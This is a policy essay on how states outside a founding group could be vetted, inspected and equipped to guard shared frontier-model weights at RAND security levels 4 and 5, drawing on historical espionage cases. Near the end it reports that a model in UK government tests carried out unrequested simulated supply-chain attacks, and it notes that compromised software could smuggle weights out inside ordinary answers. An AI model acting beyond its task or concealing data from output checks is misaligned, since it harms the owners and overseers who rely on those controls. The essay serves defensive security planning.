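A routine inspection in late 2017 would have come before the change of minister and the raid. The Council of the European Union plans its visits a year at a time, but it also provides for another visit after a serious leak or when the EU learns of fundamental changes in a state's security arrangements. A joint project would also need a list of events that trigger a visit, such as the sudden removal of the head of counter-intelligence. It shouldn't rely on the entrant's government to report these events, since that government may have caused them.

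### What a visit can't reveal

A state has good reason to hide its worst failures. Admitting that a spy worked in the vetting office for ten years would cast doubt on everyone that person cleared. It might also ruin an operation to feed the spy false information, and it would embarrass ministers. If the state could also lose access to frontier models, officials would be even more reluctant to admit the failure. The founders could reduce this reluctance by promising to treat a failure that a state discloses and repairs more leniently than one they discover themselves, but an entrant would believe the promise only if it had seen the founders keep it.

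Inspectors can also be a security risk to the host. Vetting files record people's debts, affairs, illnesses and relatives abroad, which a spy service needs to know to recruit or blackmail them. Many of the people competent to judge these files work for intelligence services, as did the whole inspection team in Austria. A host that let them copy the files of everyone who guards its weights would give a foreign service a list of targets. Even if the inspectors are honest, their report can leak. A newspaper published the Austrian findings within nine months of the visit.

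To keep names hidden, inspectors could choose case numbers at random and read the files with identifying details blacked out. They could see whether the vetters followed up a suspicious payment, but they couldn't compare the person with their own records. Cryptography partly solves this problem. Two services can compare lists so that one of them learns which names appear on both and neither sees the rest of the other's list. For example, the founders could find out whether a known foreign agent held an Austrian or Emirati clearance without collecting the names of everyone else who did.

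A state could also falsify the records its vetting relies on. Most of what vetters know about a person comes from that person's own country, including police files, tax returns and interviews with neighbours. If the state has deleted a conviction or invented a career, the file will still look complete to an inspector. The inspector can check a few entries by calling a university or former employer abroad, but someone who has never left the country will have few such entries.

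### Joint vetting and other partial remedies

In joint vetting, the founders' and the entrant's investigators would examine candidates together, and both would have to approve anyone who could reach the weights. This helps more when the two investigations use different evidence. Suppose the entrant's vetters miss 40% of spies and the founders' vetters miss 50%. If their mistakes are independent, only 20% of spies would get past both. If the founders read the same files and interview the same referees, they may miss everyone the entrant missed, and 40% would still get through. The founders should therefore concentrate on sources the entrant doesn't control, such as records of foreign travel and overseas bank accounts, and their own intelligence.

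Joint vetting is practical only for the weight enclave. If only a few dozen people could reach the weights, as some of RAND's experts wanted, the founders could investigate all of them. They couldn't investigate the thousands of police officers, spies and officials whose work protects the site indirectly. Joint vetting would also have done little about a minister like Kickl, who reached his post through an election and a coalition agreement.

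Privacy law and national pride would both make it harder for outsiders to vet an entrant's staff. A citizen might reasonably refuse to tell a foreign service about their marriage and finances, and the entrant might not want foreigners deciding which of its citizens could work in its data centre. The founders would find it easier to ask for these checks if they accepted the same ones on their own custodians.

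The project could instead employ the custodians itself and draw them from several members. A government that wanted a secret copy of the weights would then have to corrupt people who didn't depend on it for their salaries or careers. Mixed teams also make it harder for a single spy service to control both people in a two-person rule. But an international employer would still depend on national vetting. The Council of the European Union, for example, relies on an assurance from a member state's authority when it gives its own officials access to secrets. The project's employees would also live in the entrant's territory, under its police and courts, and local recruits would probably have family there. The employees could refuse a minister's order to copy the weights, but they might not be able to stop soldiers from entering the building.

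The founders' own intelligence on the entrant is the only remedy that doesn't need the entrant's cooperation. The German letter of 2019 shows one way to use it. Inspectors can ask the state about past penetrations, some of which they already know about, and see which ones it admits.

The founders can also use the result to estimate roughly how many penetrations remain hidden, by a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose the founders know of five penetrations in the past 20 years. The entrant, without being told which ones they know about, discloses eight, including two of those five. It has disclosed two-fifths of the cases the founders can check. If it has disclosed the same share of all its penetrations, the total is 8 ÷ 0.4, or 20. The estimate is crude with numbers this small, and it is likely to be too low because allies exchange tips and so tend to know about the same cases. But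 two out of five is a bad result whatever the total, and the founders would have reason to ask whether the entrant had concealed the other three or never noticed them.

Intelligence of this kind is hard to use openly. If the founders tell the entrant which cases it left out, they may expose the source who told them. If they refuse access without explanation, an honest entrant can't correct a mistake, and a founder that wants to keep out a commercial rival can claim to have secret evidence. The founders also may not trust each other with the intelligence. In the Austrian case, each partner service decided for itself what to withhold, which it could do because it controlled its own secrets. Members of a joint project would share one set of weights, so a founder that distrusted the entrant couldn't withhold only its own part.

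## What happened when states tied secret-sharing to security?

States have long attached security conditions to sharing weapon designs, intelligence and military aircraft. The record is hard to interpret, because a government that wants to refuse a partner for political reasons can cite the partner's weak security instead.

| Case | Condition | Evidence | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
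| Britain, 1943–58 | At first, Britain's own clearance of its scientists; by 1958, agreed security rules and "substantial progress" on its own bomb | Decoded Soviet messages, later British weapon tests | US ban in 1946, stalled talks in 1950, agreement in 1958 | Sharing of weapon secrets that still continues |
| Australia, 1947–50 | Security substantially equal to America's | Decoded Soviet messages | US cut-off in 1948 | A new security service, and a gradual return of access |
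| The Netherlands, 1970–75 | Common security rules among three partners | A colleague's warnings about an employee | The partners stayed together | Pakistan obtained centrifuge designs |
| Turkey, 2017–19 | No Russian S-400 missile system | Delivery of the system | Expulsion from the F-35 programme | Turkey kept the missiles and got no aircraft |
| Japan, 2024 | No formal test, but allies expected clearances | Gaps in Japanese law | A new clearance law | Too early to judge |

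### Britain and the bomb

Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist who fled to Britain in 1933. *‘What did you do to them Klaus?’* (Kassimeris and Price, 2023) describes how Britain cleared him for its atomic bomb project despite MI5's concerns, after the physicist Rudolf Peierls vouched for him. In peacetime, Britain would have refused many scientists with communist sympathies, but during the war it needed their skills. According to the UK Government's *What’s the Context?* (2020), Fuchs worked in the United States from 1943 on the Manhattan Project, which developed the bomb. He later moved to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed it.

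The Americans relied on Britain's clearance of the British scientists and did not conduct their own investigations. One MI5 officer thought Fuchs would be less of a security risk in America because he would find it hard to contact communists there. In New York, Fuchs passed secrets to a Soviet courier.

American checks were no better after the war. According to a note in the Truman Library (1950), a senior official reported that Fuchs had returned in 1947 for meetings at the US Atomic Energy Commission, which admitted him based on letters he brought. Nobody used the regular security channels or told the FBI. MI5 watched Fuchs for several months that year and found nothing, because he had temporarily stopped meeting his Soviet handlers.

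By then Congress had already cut Britain off through the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, which barred the exchange of atomic secrets with every other country. An amended version of this rule remains in the U.S. Code's *Policy of Commission*, which bars such exchanges until "effective and enforceable international safeguards" exist, apart from exceptions that Congress has since added. Better vetting in Britain could not have met this condition. Another British atomic scientist, Alan Nunn May, had confessed to spying in February 1946, which probably hurt Britain's case, but Fuchs's spying was still unknown.

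In late 1949 Washington was discussing an atomic partnership with Britain and Canada. The second stage of the talks was still going on in mid-December, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1949), the record of the British parliament. Police arrested Fuchs on 2 February 1950. Four days later, congressmen were predicting new opposition to sharing weapon secrets with the two allies, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive, and the talks ended without an agreement.

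British vetting and an earlier round of surveillance had failed to expose Fuchs as a spy. The evidence against him came from Venona, an American programme that decoded Soviet messages. MI5's *Klaus Fuchs* explains that the messages narrowed the suspects to Fuchs and Peierls, but that Venona was too secret to use in court. MI5 intercepted Fuchs's letters and calls from July 1949, again without result, so it sent an interrogator to get a confession.

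Attlee's government realised that it had to convince Washington it was committed to better security. Kassimeris and Price describe its answer, "positive vetting", in which investigators looked into a person's life instead of only checking for a name in existing files. American, British and Canadian officials met in Washington in June 1950 to compare their standards. Britain announced its full vetting scheme in January 1952, after two of its diplomats, Guy Burgess and Donald Maclean, had fled to Moscow. By that December, a Tripartite Security Working Group (1952) of American, British and French officials was reporting on how to put agreed security standards into practice.

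None of this restored Britain's access to American bomb designs. Britain tested its own atomic bomb in October 1952 and first tested hydrogen bombs in 1957. The Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, which frightened American officials into cooperating more closely with their allies. Congress amended the law on 2 July 1958, more than six years after Britain announced its vetting reform.

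The amended law, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, lets the president authorise an exchange of information about atomic weapons if several conditions hold:

- The other nation has made "substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons".
- The information is necessary to improve its ability to design, develop or make them.
- It is contributing substantially to mutual defence.
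- The exchange will promote American security without unreasonable risk to it.

The congressional committee that handled the amendment set a strict standard for "substantial progress". A nation had to be able to make several types of weapon by itself, with its own laboratories, factories and test site. Having tested a few weapons was not enough. Among America's allies, only Britain came close.

The two governments signed their agreement the next day, and it came into force on 4 August 1958. Its text, published in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy* (1959), bars either side from letting its security standards fall below those in effect when the agreement began. Each may specify which categories of people see its secrets, and neither may pass the other's secrets to a third country unless the other agrees or has already given that country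 the same information. A joint AI project could copy the ban on lowering standards, since a state might otherwise pass the test and then relax its security. But the project would need to raise the minimum as attackers improved.

Security was therefore a condition in 1958, but whether an ally got the designs depended on its nuclear capability. The same amendment allowed allies with no bomb to receive less sensitive information for purposes such as training and defence planning. Within a year, Canada, France, West Germany, Greece, the Netherlands and Turkey had signed narrower agreements. France had helped to write common security standards, but it did not test a bomb until 1960.

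In July 1958 the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told parliament that American law still barred the transfer of complete weapons and manufactured nuclear components, even to Britain (Hansard, *United Kingdom and USA Atomic Energy*). An amendment to the 1958 agreement, signed in May 1959, let Britain buy parts of atomic weapons other than the warheads (Hansard, *Atomic Energy Anglo-American Agreement*). The arrangement has lasted, and in 2024 President Biden sent Congress a further amendment (Biden 2024, *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting an Amendment to the 1958 Agreement*).

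The capability test has a security rationale, since helping a state that already has the bomb doesn't create a new nuclear power, and the helper may learn something in return. But if the same test were applied to AI, the weights would go to states that could already build a comparable model and so need them least. A state with excellent security but no frontier laboratory would fail the test.

### Australia loses its access

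In June 1947 American officials told Norman Makin, Australia's ambassador, what conditions his country had to meet to receive American military secrets. *Makin to Chifley* records the terms he passed to his prime minister, Ben Chifley. Australia could not release the information to another nation and had to give it "substantially the same degree of security" as it received in the United States. The Americans treated each member of the British Commonwealth as a separate government for this purpose, so Australia could not rely on Britain's standing.

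At first the arrangement went well. Australia was building a missile range with Britain and needed technical data. In October, Makin reported in a second cable, *Makin to Chifley* (1947), that Washington had approved releasing information on how to run such ranges. He expected data on the missiles themselves to follow, which was more than Australia had hoped for at that stage.

Meanwhile, Soviet messages decoded by the Venona project had shown that Soviet intelligence was obtaining documents from Australia's Department of External Affairs. The head of MI5, Percy Sillitoe, flew to Canberra in early 1948 to warn Chifley. According to Labour History Canberra's *Venona and the banning of the Communist Party of Australia*, he offered only vague details of a missing file and the names of some officials. Chifley was sceptical after his staff accounted for the files and found nothing incriminating.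 Britain then obtained American permission to tell him and two of his ministers about the decoded messages.

The same chronology dates the American ban on sending classified information to Australia to 20 May 1948, though other accounts put it in June. A summary of a British file in History Commons describes American threats to stop sharing with Britain as well. It also describes attempts to settle the matter without telling the Australians how poorly Washington rated their security, even though Australia was expected to fix the problem.

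Chifley's government founded the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO) on 16 March 1949, with MI5's help and on MI5's model. According to the Australian magazine Overland, the government acted reluctantly, under British and American pressure, to trace the leaks. A month later Frederick Shedden, the top official in the defence department, went to Washington to ask for the ban to end.

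The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1949) records Shedden's meeting with Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, on 20 April. Shedden said that Australia's defence organisation had no leaks, and that MI5 believed Australian safeguards would equal Britain's once ASIO was working. Acheson asked when that would be. Shedden could say only that ASIO's director had begun choosing staff by the start of the month, though other agencies had already investigated people and compiled files. Nine days later Shedden cabled home that the Americans would not restore the flow of information. In *Dedman to Shedden* (1949), the defence minister replied that this was disappointing but "not unexpected".

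The Americans had a good reason to refuse, since ASIO was five weeks old and had no record to examine. MI5's assurance that Australian security equalled Britain's was also worth less than it seemed, because the British system had missed Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy who was still working at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre.

By July the foreign minister, H. V. Evatt, could tell Chifley that everyone in his department whose work might involve secret defence papers had been through a security check, and that the investigators were understood to be entirely satisfied with the results so far (Evatt, 1949, *Evatt to Chifley*). Because the documents had leaked from this department, a clean result could have worried American officials as much as it reassured the Australian government.

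Chifley lost office in December 1949 to a conservative coalition led by Robert Menzies. Access returned in stages, and more fully under Menzies. ASIO's founding and the change of government came nine months apart, so their effects are hard to separate.

The *Department of State Policy Statement* of April 1950 seems to favour a political explanation. It attributes warmer relations to Evatt's departure and the new foreign minister's wish for close cooperation, and it doesn't mention ASIO. But its drafters believed no evidence linked Australia's Communist Party to the Soviet embassy. The decoded Venona messages had pointed to a party official as the go-between, so the drafters had probably not seen them. Their silence about security is therefore weak evidence that it didn't matter.

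The discovery of the leaks is the most likely reason Washington cut off Australia's access. In October 1947, a few months before the cut-off, Washington was widening that access, even though Evatt was already foreign minister and already irritating the Americans. Politics probably affected how soon they were willing to believe that Australia had repaired the damage.

Australian politicians also used the ban against each other. Historic Hansard's *House of Representatives* (1948) records that on 1 October 1948 a member asked Chifley whether Washington was withholding atomic secrets, and whether opposition leaders had caused this by revealing the contents of confidential documents. The National Library of New Zealand's *State Secrets Revealed in Federal House by the Opposition* reports that the opposition accused ministers of repeatedly denying that America had refused to share. Founders that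 secretly fail an entrant should expect the news to come out, perhaps before an election.

### A centrifuge secret leaves the Netherlands

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed the Treaty of Almelo on 4 March 1970, agreeing to develop gas centrifuges together. These machines spin uranium gas rapidly to separate out the type that reactors and bombs need. The treaty bound the three to common rules on classification and security, which each country applied on its own territory. Their joint company, Urenco, built one of its plants in the Dutch town of Almelo.

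In May 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took a job with FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. He had only a limited clearance but was soon visiting the Almelo plant. In late 1974 he spent 16 days there helping to translate secret German centrifuge designs into Dutch. Frits Veerman, a photographer at the firm, became suspicious and warned his superiors.

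Dutch security officials were also watching Khan, and in October 1975 his employer moved him away from centrifuge work. That December he went to Pakistan and did not return to his job. He had acquired centrifuge designs and the names of companies that could supply the parts. Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister at the time, claimed in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Netherlands not to arrest Khan so that the agency could keep following him. If he was right, the failure to stop Khan was partly deliberate.

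An Amsterdam court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983 of trying to obtain secret information. An appeal court overturned the verdict two years later because he had not properly received the summons. The Netherlands stayed in the partnership, and the plant at Almelo grew.

The partners had admitted the Netherlands for its centrifuge technology as well as its reliability. Its alliances and stable government had made it a natural founder, but they did not stop a translator at a subcontractor from copying German secrets. Its technology protected it after this failure, because expelling the Netherlands would have broken up the project.

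Khan's limited clearance should have kept him away from the designs, but nobody enforced the limit. An inspector could have found this weakness. An auditor of a weight enclave could test for it by picking a few contractors with low clearances and trying to get through restricted doors with their passes.

### Turkey chooses the Russian missiles

Turkey joined the development of the F-35 fighter in 2002 and planned to buy 100. Turkish companies made more than 900 of its parts. In December 2017 Turkey finalised a deal to buy the S-400, a Russian air-defence system. American officials feared that the system's radars would collect data on the F-35 that could help Russia detect it, especially if Russian technicians came with the equipment.

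The United States told Turkey that it could have the F-35 or Russia's S-400 missile system, but not both. In June 2019 the Pentagon gave Turkey until 31 July to give up the S-400 purchase. The first components arrived near Ankara on 12 July, and five days later the White House announced Turkey's removal from the F-35 programme. That December Congress barred by law any transfer of the F-35 to Turkey while it possessed the S-400.

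Australia had struggled to learn what its partners held against it, whereas Turkey knew the American condition well in advance and received its Russian S-400 air defense system by cargo plane in public view. The United States acted on a risk that would begin once the S-400 and the F-35 operated near each other, and did not claim that Turkey had already leaked anything.

Turkey objected that Greece, another NATO member, had owned Russian S-300 missiles for years. The objection has some force, although the S-300 is an older system that reached Greece by way of Cyprus in a regional compromise. Turkey also proposed a joint technical group to study the danger, but the United States declined. Relations between the two countries were already poor because of the war in Syria and the failed Turkish coup of 2016, which made a compromise less likely. But the security concern was specific, and American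 officials had raised it before the missiles reached Turkey.

Turkey's industrial role didn't protect it. Turkey was much easier to replace than the Dutch had been, and the Pentagon decided that finding new suppliers was worth the expected cost of at least $500 million.

The threat of expulsion did not change Turkey's decision, but the United States still had the first jets because it had kept them in the country for pilot training after formally handing them over in June 2018. A joint AI project that had already delivered its weights could not have kept them from an expelled member.

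### Japan changes its law before anyone tests it

Japan's secrecy law of 2013 covers defence, diplomacy, espionage and terrorism. Nearly all the people cleared under it were government employees. Japanese companies complained that this shut them out of some foreign projects, because their partners could not show secret material to engineers who lacked a recognised clearance.

An expert panel began work on a new security clearance system for Japan in February 2023. On 10 May 2024 parliament passed the Act on the Protection and Utilization of Critical Economic Security Information, which took effect on 16 May 2025. It covers government-held secrets about infrastructure and important supply chains, and lets the state clear company staff who need to see them. With the person's consent, investigators look at any links to espionage or terrorism, including the nationality of close family members.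 They also examine criminal records, past handling of information, drug use, mental health, drinking and debts. People who leak the secrets can be imprisoned for up to five years.

No ally had formally made the law a condition of access. The government justified it partly by Japan's need to protect economic secrets and partly by the hope of wider cooperation with countries that already had such systems. Japan had been an American ally for more than 70 years, and the two governments had signed a general agreement on protecting military secrets in 2007, but this had not been enough to get company engineers into classified meetings.

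The law gives foreign governments a clearance system to inspect, but they still have to accept Japanese clearances as equivalent to their own. A clearance lasts up to ten years, whereas the draft SL5 standard would require custodians of model weights to be rescreened every 13 months. Japan could build on the new system, but it would need much stricter rules for those few people. The law took effect just over two years after the panel first met, and training enough investigators may take longer.

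### Stolen designs and stolen weights

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, about four years after Fuchs described the American design. Pakistan did not make weapons-grade uranium until the early 1980s, more than five years after Khan left the Netherlands. Both states had to build factories and acquire scarce materials before they could turn stolen knowledge into a weapon. This gave other governments time to notice, and they tried to block Pakistan's purchases.

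Stolen weights would give no such warning, because a thief needs only computing power to use them. A state that already has a data centre could run the model within days. The founders could restrict chip exports, but a rival state may already have enough chips. Weights therefore need stronger security than centrifuge drawings did.

States can also share nuclear secrets a piece at a time. Under the 1958 agreement, the owner of weapon information decides whether the other side needs it, and the Americans held back complete weapons even from Britain. Model weights can't be shared this way because part of the file has little use. The founders therefore can't test an entrant's security by first sending it a tenth of their newest model.

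Weights are in one respect easier to share than centrifuge designs, because they go out of date faster. Around 2000, Khan's network was selling Libya centrifuges based on designs from the early 1970s, and they were still dangerous. Most frontier models from 2026 will be of little use to a thief in 2050.

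## Could a state outside the founding group reach levels 4 and 5?

An entrant asked to meet SL4 today would have to match, and probably exceed, the security of the companies that make the models. The outlook for SL5 is less clear. The SL5 Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029, while RAND says the technology for one kind of SL5 site already exists.

### How secure are the AI companies?

Companies rarely say which RAND level their own security meets. Anthropic, for example, says that confidential inference, which makes data readable only on servers that can prove they are trustworthy, is part of its effort to protect its models from the attackers in RAND's framework. This tells outsiders what Anthropic is working on, but not which attackers it could stop.

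Most outside estimates are from 2024 or 2025. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, estimated that most frontier companies had nearly finished SL2 and were moving to SL3, that a few had perhaps begun SL4, and that some were much further behind. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force and based this estimate on her own dealings with the companies. She also said some researchers still kept weights on their laptops.

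Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 framework, wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a determined operation by a leading state. Nevo also criticised the companies' plans. Google DeepMind then intended only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures at its comparable threshold. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* covered an outside investigation that reached a similar conclusion about both data centres and companies.

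The companies may have improved since then, but there is little public confirmation. In its 2026 work on research secrets, RAND says only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures for the lower levels. Experts are also still working on standards for those levels. In July, NIST (2026) held a workshop on AI data centres whose programme included a talk on an SL3 standard from RAND and another on the SL5 draft.

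The newest evidence comes from break-ins, including one at Anthropic in October 2026. Cathedral, a start-up founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, got into Anthropic's business systems through flaws in other companies' software. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral was taking part in a scheme that rewards researchers for finding flaws, though Anthropic accused it of breaking the rules. Its AI agents reached salary data, meeting transcripts and staff messages in less than 12 hours. Anthropic says they did not reach source code or weights, and that it cut off their access the same day.

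Mint's *AI national security threat* reports the arrest of a suspected insider at OpenAI, an engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. Hayes writes in *Nvidia's Spy Scandal Exposes Leaks in America's Prized AI Secrets*, a second-hand account, that friendly hackers reportedly got into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts within 72 hours. Hayes also quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit: "We are not able to adequately secure AI developments."

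None of these incidents is known to have exposed a frontier model's weights, and a company can guard its weights much better than its payroll. But a start-up working for a few days has far fewer resources than an OC4 operation, and a spy who can read staff messages and salaries can learn whom to recruit. On this evidence, the leading companies are still working towards SL4.

### Why the two timetables for SL5 differ

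Thiergart and colleagues want companies to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. The slow work on buildings, chips and staff would have to be finished before that decision, so they want it to start now. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, on the present course, AI will probably be automating AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) seems to contradict this. RAND says engineers can use proven technology to build centres today that would protect trained models at SL5. But these centres are for inference, which means running a finished model to get answers, while the Task Force is designing for companies that also train models and experiment on them.

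| | A company developing models | RAND's inference centre |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Training, experiments and running models | Running a finished model |
| Software | Changes constantly | Fixed |
| People near the system | Researchers and operators | A restricted group |
| Data coming in | Huge amounts of training material | Users' requests |
| Readiness | The Task Force's aim is 2028 or 2029 | The technology exists |

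Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that keeping research secrets from the strongest states could require limits on remote work, travel and communication. Some of the measures might need government support and years of preparation. An inference centre avoids much of this because its operators don't need to know how to build the next model.

In 2025 Thiergart listed as an open question whether anyone could keep running a model for users at SL5. RAND has since said that it is possible under tight restrictions. Nevo had already suggested starting with small pilot centres that run models but don't do the main training, then moving on to full-scale centres. The pilots could also be used in an emergency to protect models whose importance became clear only after training.

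RAND's claim is about available technology. RAND recommends starting on detailed design and prototypes, so a state can't yet order a finished and tested centre.

### How the inference centre works

*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) describes a way to design such a site. The designers start with the losses the owner can't accept, before considering particular threats or controls. They then decide how available the system must be, what it connects to, how materials enter and leave, and where people need to be present. Each decision trades some usefulness for protection.

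RAND's design first separates the part of the system that holds the weights from the part that deals with users, so someone who breaks into the user-facing computers doesn't automatically reach the weights.

Data diodes, which are links that carry data in only one direction, control traffic between partitions. In a common type, an optical fibre has a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so software cannot reverse the flow.

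RAND also wants formally verified protocols for data that crosses from one partition to another. Engineers specify exactly which messages the protocol allows and prove mathematically that it accepts no others. They apply this approach from the overall concept down to the circuits and leave out any feature the centre doesn't need, because a simpler system gives attackers fewer places to look for flaws and makes the proofs easier.

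In a centre of this kind, an analyst might ask the model to summarise a thousand documents. The text goes in through one diode, and a small device checks that it has a permitted format. The model generates its answer where the weights are stored, and a second device checks the answer's format and length before it leaves through another diode. A spy who controls the analyst's computer can ask the model questions but can't install a program alongside the weights, because the protocol has no message for installing one.

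The outgoing link is still a weak point. If someone corrupted the software before installation, it could hide pieces of the weights in normal-looking answers, and a format check might not catch them. The centre would therefore need a strict limit on outgoing data.

The chips' own security features, which still fall short of the Task Force's requirements, may matter less in this design. If the computer a chip is plugged into runs only a few fixed and verified programs, the chip's protection becomes a second line of defence, which may explain why RAND can rely on existing technology. But someone who physically seized the machines would face only the defences of commercial chips.

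Fixed software makes the centre less useful because the owner can't quickly repair a newly discovered flaw, and every new model requires another controlled delivery. RAND recommends these centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, where users may accept such limits. They would not suit a state that wanted to offer the model to all its businesses or train it further.

### What an entrant would have to find

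An entrant depends on chip makers for the security features that SL5 requires, and a small state ordering a few thousand chips has little bargaining power over how they are designed. It would do better to buy the same chips as the founders, who could negotiate for the whole project.

NVIDIA already proposes a way to run a company's model on a customer's premises. The model arrives encrypted, and attestation checks the hardware and software. NVIDIA says the model's owner "retains exclusive control" of the weights, though this is a vendor's claim about its own product. The customer would host an encrypted copy of the model, which falls short of custody of the weights.

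Trusted suppliers are scarce for much more than chips. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank IAPS, predicts that power and permit shortages will push many AI data centres outside the West, where they will be especially vulnerable. The investigation covered by TIME says China controls most manufacturing of some critical parts, such as generators and transformers, and could delay deliveries. According to ASPI's *Early Edition* (2026), the head of the Australian security service ASIO has warned that adversaries could gain control of data centres through undeclared foreign money.

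The number of vetted staff depends heavily on what the centre does. Keeping two authorised people in one red zone around the clock takes 17,520 working hours a year. At 1,700 hours per person, that requires 11 people, not counting those who escort technicians or staff a second zone. A modest inference centre might therefore need a few dozen trusted people, which most states could find. A research laboratory might need hundreds or thousands. Thiergart says that American AI companies already depend on many foreign specialists and that the US clearance process is too slow for them. An entrant with fewer experts of its own would have more difficulty.

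Counter-intelligence is harder to build. ASPI reports that attackers had covert access to the state networks of Bulgaria, a NATO and EU member, for five years before a new national cybersecurity system found them in 2026. The networks were not a weight enclave, but an intruder in government systems might find building plans, contracts or staff records that help with an attack on one. Most models stay near the frontier for less than five years, so such a state might not discover a theft until the weights were obsolete.

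Cost again depends on the task. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 centres in the United States would cost tens of billions of dollars, and thinks they are unlikely to be built without government support. That is far more than the roughly €1 billion for the new European laboratory's first phase. Small inference centres would cost much less, but they would not give an entrant a frontier research programme.

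A data centre's location can undermine its other security investments. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). The strikes cut power and set off fire-suppression systems, and the water caused additional damage. A drone can't copy weights, but a similar attack on an SL5 site would bring in firefighters and repair crews, few of them with security clearances. The site would need a way to erase the weights or their keys before those crews arrived.

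An entrant may also depend on American companies to build the centre. In November, President Trump threatened to stop these companies from building data centres overseas, or to impose a "tremendous tax" on them if they did, according to an Axios report cited by ASPI. In May 2025 he had announced agreements for frontier data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. If a site takes several years to build, the entrant has to allow for American policy changing again before it opens.

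### A state's power to vet

An entrant state has several advantages over a company in vetting. It has access to intelligence files, and its parliament can make it a crime to lie to vetters. It can also employ the custodians of the weights as officials or soldiers, limit their travel and put them under secrecy laws.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest that companies may have to rely on the government for these powers, through classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws. Nevo proposes exceptions to employment law and cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent for stricter screening. A state can start this work before secure chips are available, and the vetting system will be useful even if the founders never send the weights.

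These powers help only if officials use them, and Austria's former intelligence service never withdrew a clearance. A state may also have to recruit engineers from abroad on whom it has no files. Its legal powers can themselves threaten the weights. Brookings notes that even close allies have laws that can compel companies to disclose data or change their operations.

### When a founder is also an attacker

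SL5 is meant to stop top-priority operations by states including the United States, which would lead both of the joint projects proposed by Belfield and MacAskill. Taken literally, the test would require an entrant to show that it could keep out the National Security Agency (NSA), America's signals intelligence agency, before America gave it the weights.

Allies spy on each other. In 2020 The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged encryption machines to governments, including some allies. An entrant buying equipment on a founder's advice would have reason to consider that it might be rigged too.

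The founders already have the weights, so they could leave themselves off the list of attackers when they test how well an entrant protects the shared weights. In that test, the entrant would have to withstand the strongest states outside the project. A founder might still want to read the questions that the entrant's ministries put to the model, copy a version trained on the entrant's data, or gain a way to switch the system off.

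The entrant would still want to protect its own data from the founders, and it would struggle to prove that it had done so. American companies, which are subject to American law, design the most advanced AI chips. The entrant can inspect samples of the chips and encrypt its traffic, but the model has to process unencrypted text inside the chip.

Leaving founders off the list also creates a conflict of interest over security flaws. Suppose the NSA knows of a flaw in the encryption devices at the entrant's site. If it reports the flaw, the entrant can protect the weights better, but the NSA loses a way to spy. If it stays silent, China may find the same flaw. A treaty could require founders to report any weakness they find in approved equipment, but other members would have no reliable way to check that they did.

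The entrant also needs someone capable of testing the site. Nevo wants the NSA, the CIA and the US military's Cyber Command to attack strategically important AI systems every quarter. Few entrants have agencies of that quality. An entrant that invited the American agencies to test its site would get the best test available, but it would also show them where its defences were weakest. A founding state might later leave the project and take that knowledge with it.

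### AI attackers and the moving bar

AI can change how much work an attacker's budget buys. An OC4 operation takes 100 people a year, or roughly 200,000 hours of work. If AI agents did equally skilled work for a hypothetical $5 an hour, those hours would cost $1 million, the budget of an OC3 crime syndicate. This would remove the shortage of skilled hackers that now limits many gangs. It would not give every gang the abilities of an intelligence service, because the agents couldn't bribe a guard in person or provide a state's network of spies.

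The Cathedral break-in is some evidence of this shift. According to TechRadar, human researchers spent a few days trying to get into Anthropic before the AI agents succeeded in under 12 hours. But UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours* reports Anthropic's explanation that Cathedral tried the company's own software first and then third-party tools, so the agents may have been faster partly because they had an easier target.

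In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cyber capability, about seven months after OpenAI first treated a model as "High". In tests from the same month, the UK AI Security Institute ran an early version in a simulated environment with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* that in 29.2% of runs the model completed a supply-chain attack nobody had requested, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. A simulation can't establish that Astra could enter a weight enclave, but supply-chain attacks are one of the few ways into an isolated site.

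States outside the project will probably have similar tools soon. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind American ones across dozens of tests. If the same lag applies to hacking, a Chinese equivalent of Astra would arrive around March 2027. A model from the Chinese company Z.AI has already carried out complex cyberattacks in simulation, according to Mint, which cites a Reuters report on research by the security firm Irregular.

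AI could make attacks cheaper faster than an entrant can build a secure site. Suppose AI halves the cost of a given operation every year. An attack that costs $10 million when construction begins will cost $1.25 million when the site opens three years later. The site could have every defence in the original SL4 plan and already be out of date. Founders that used RAND's levels in a treaty would need to update the measures and the attacker budgets regularly.

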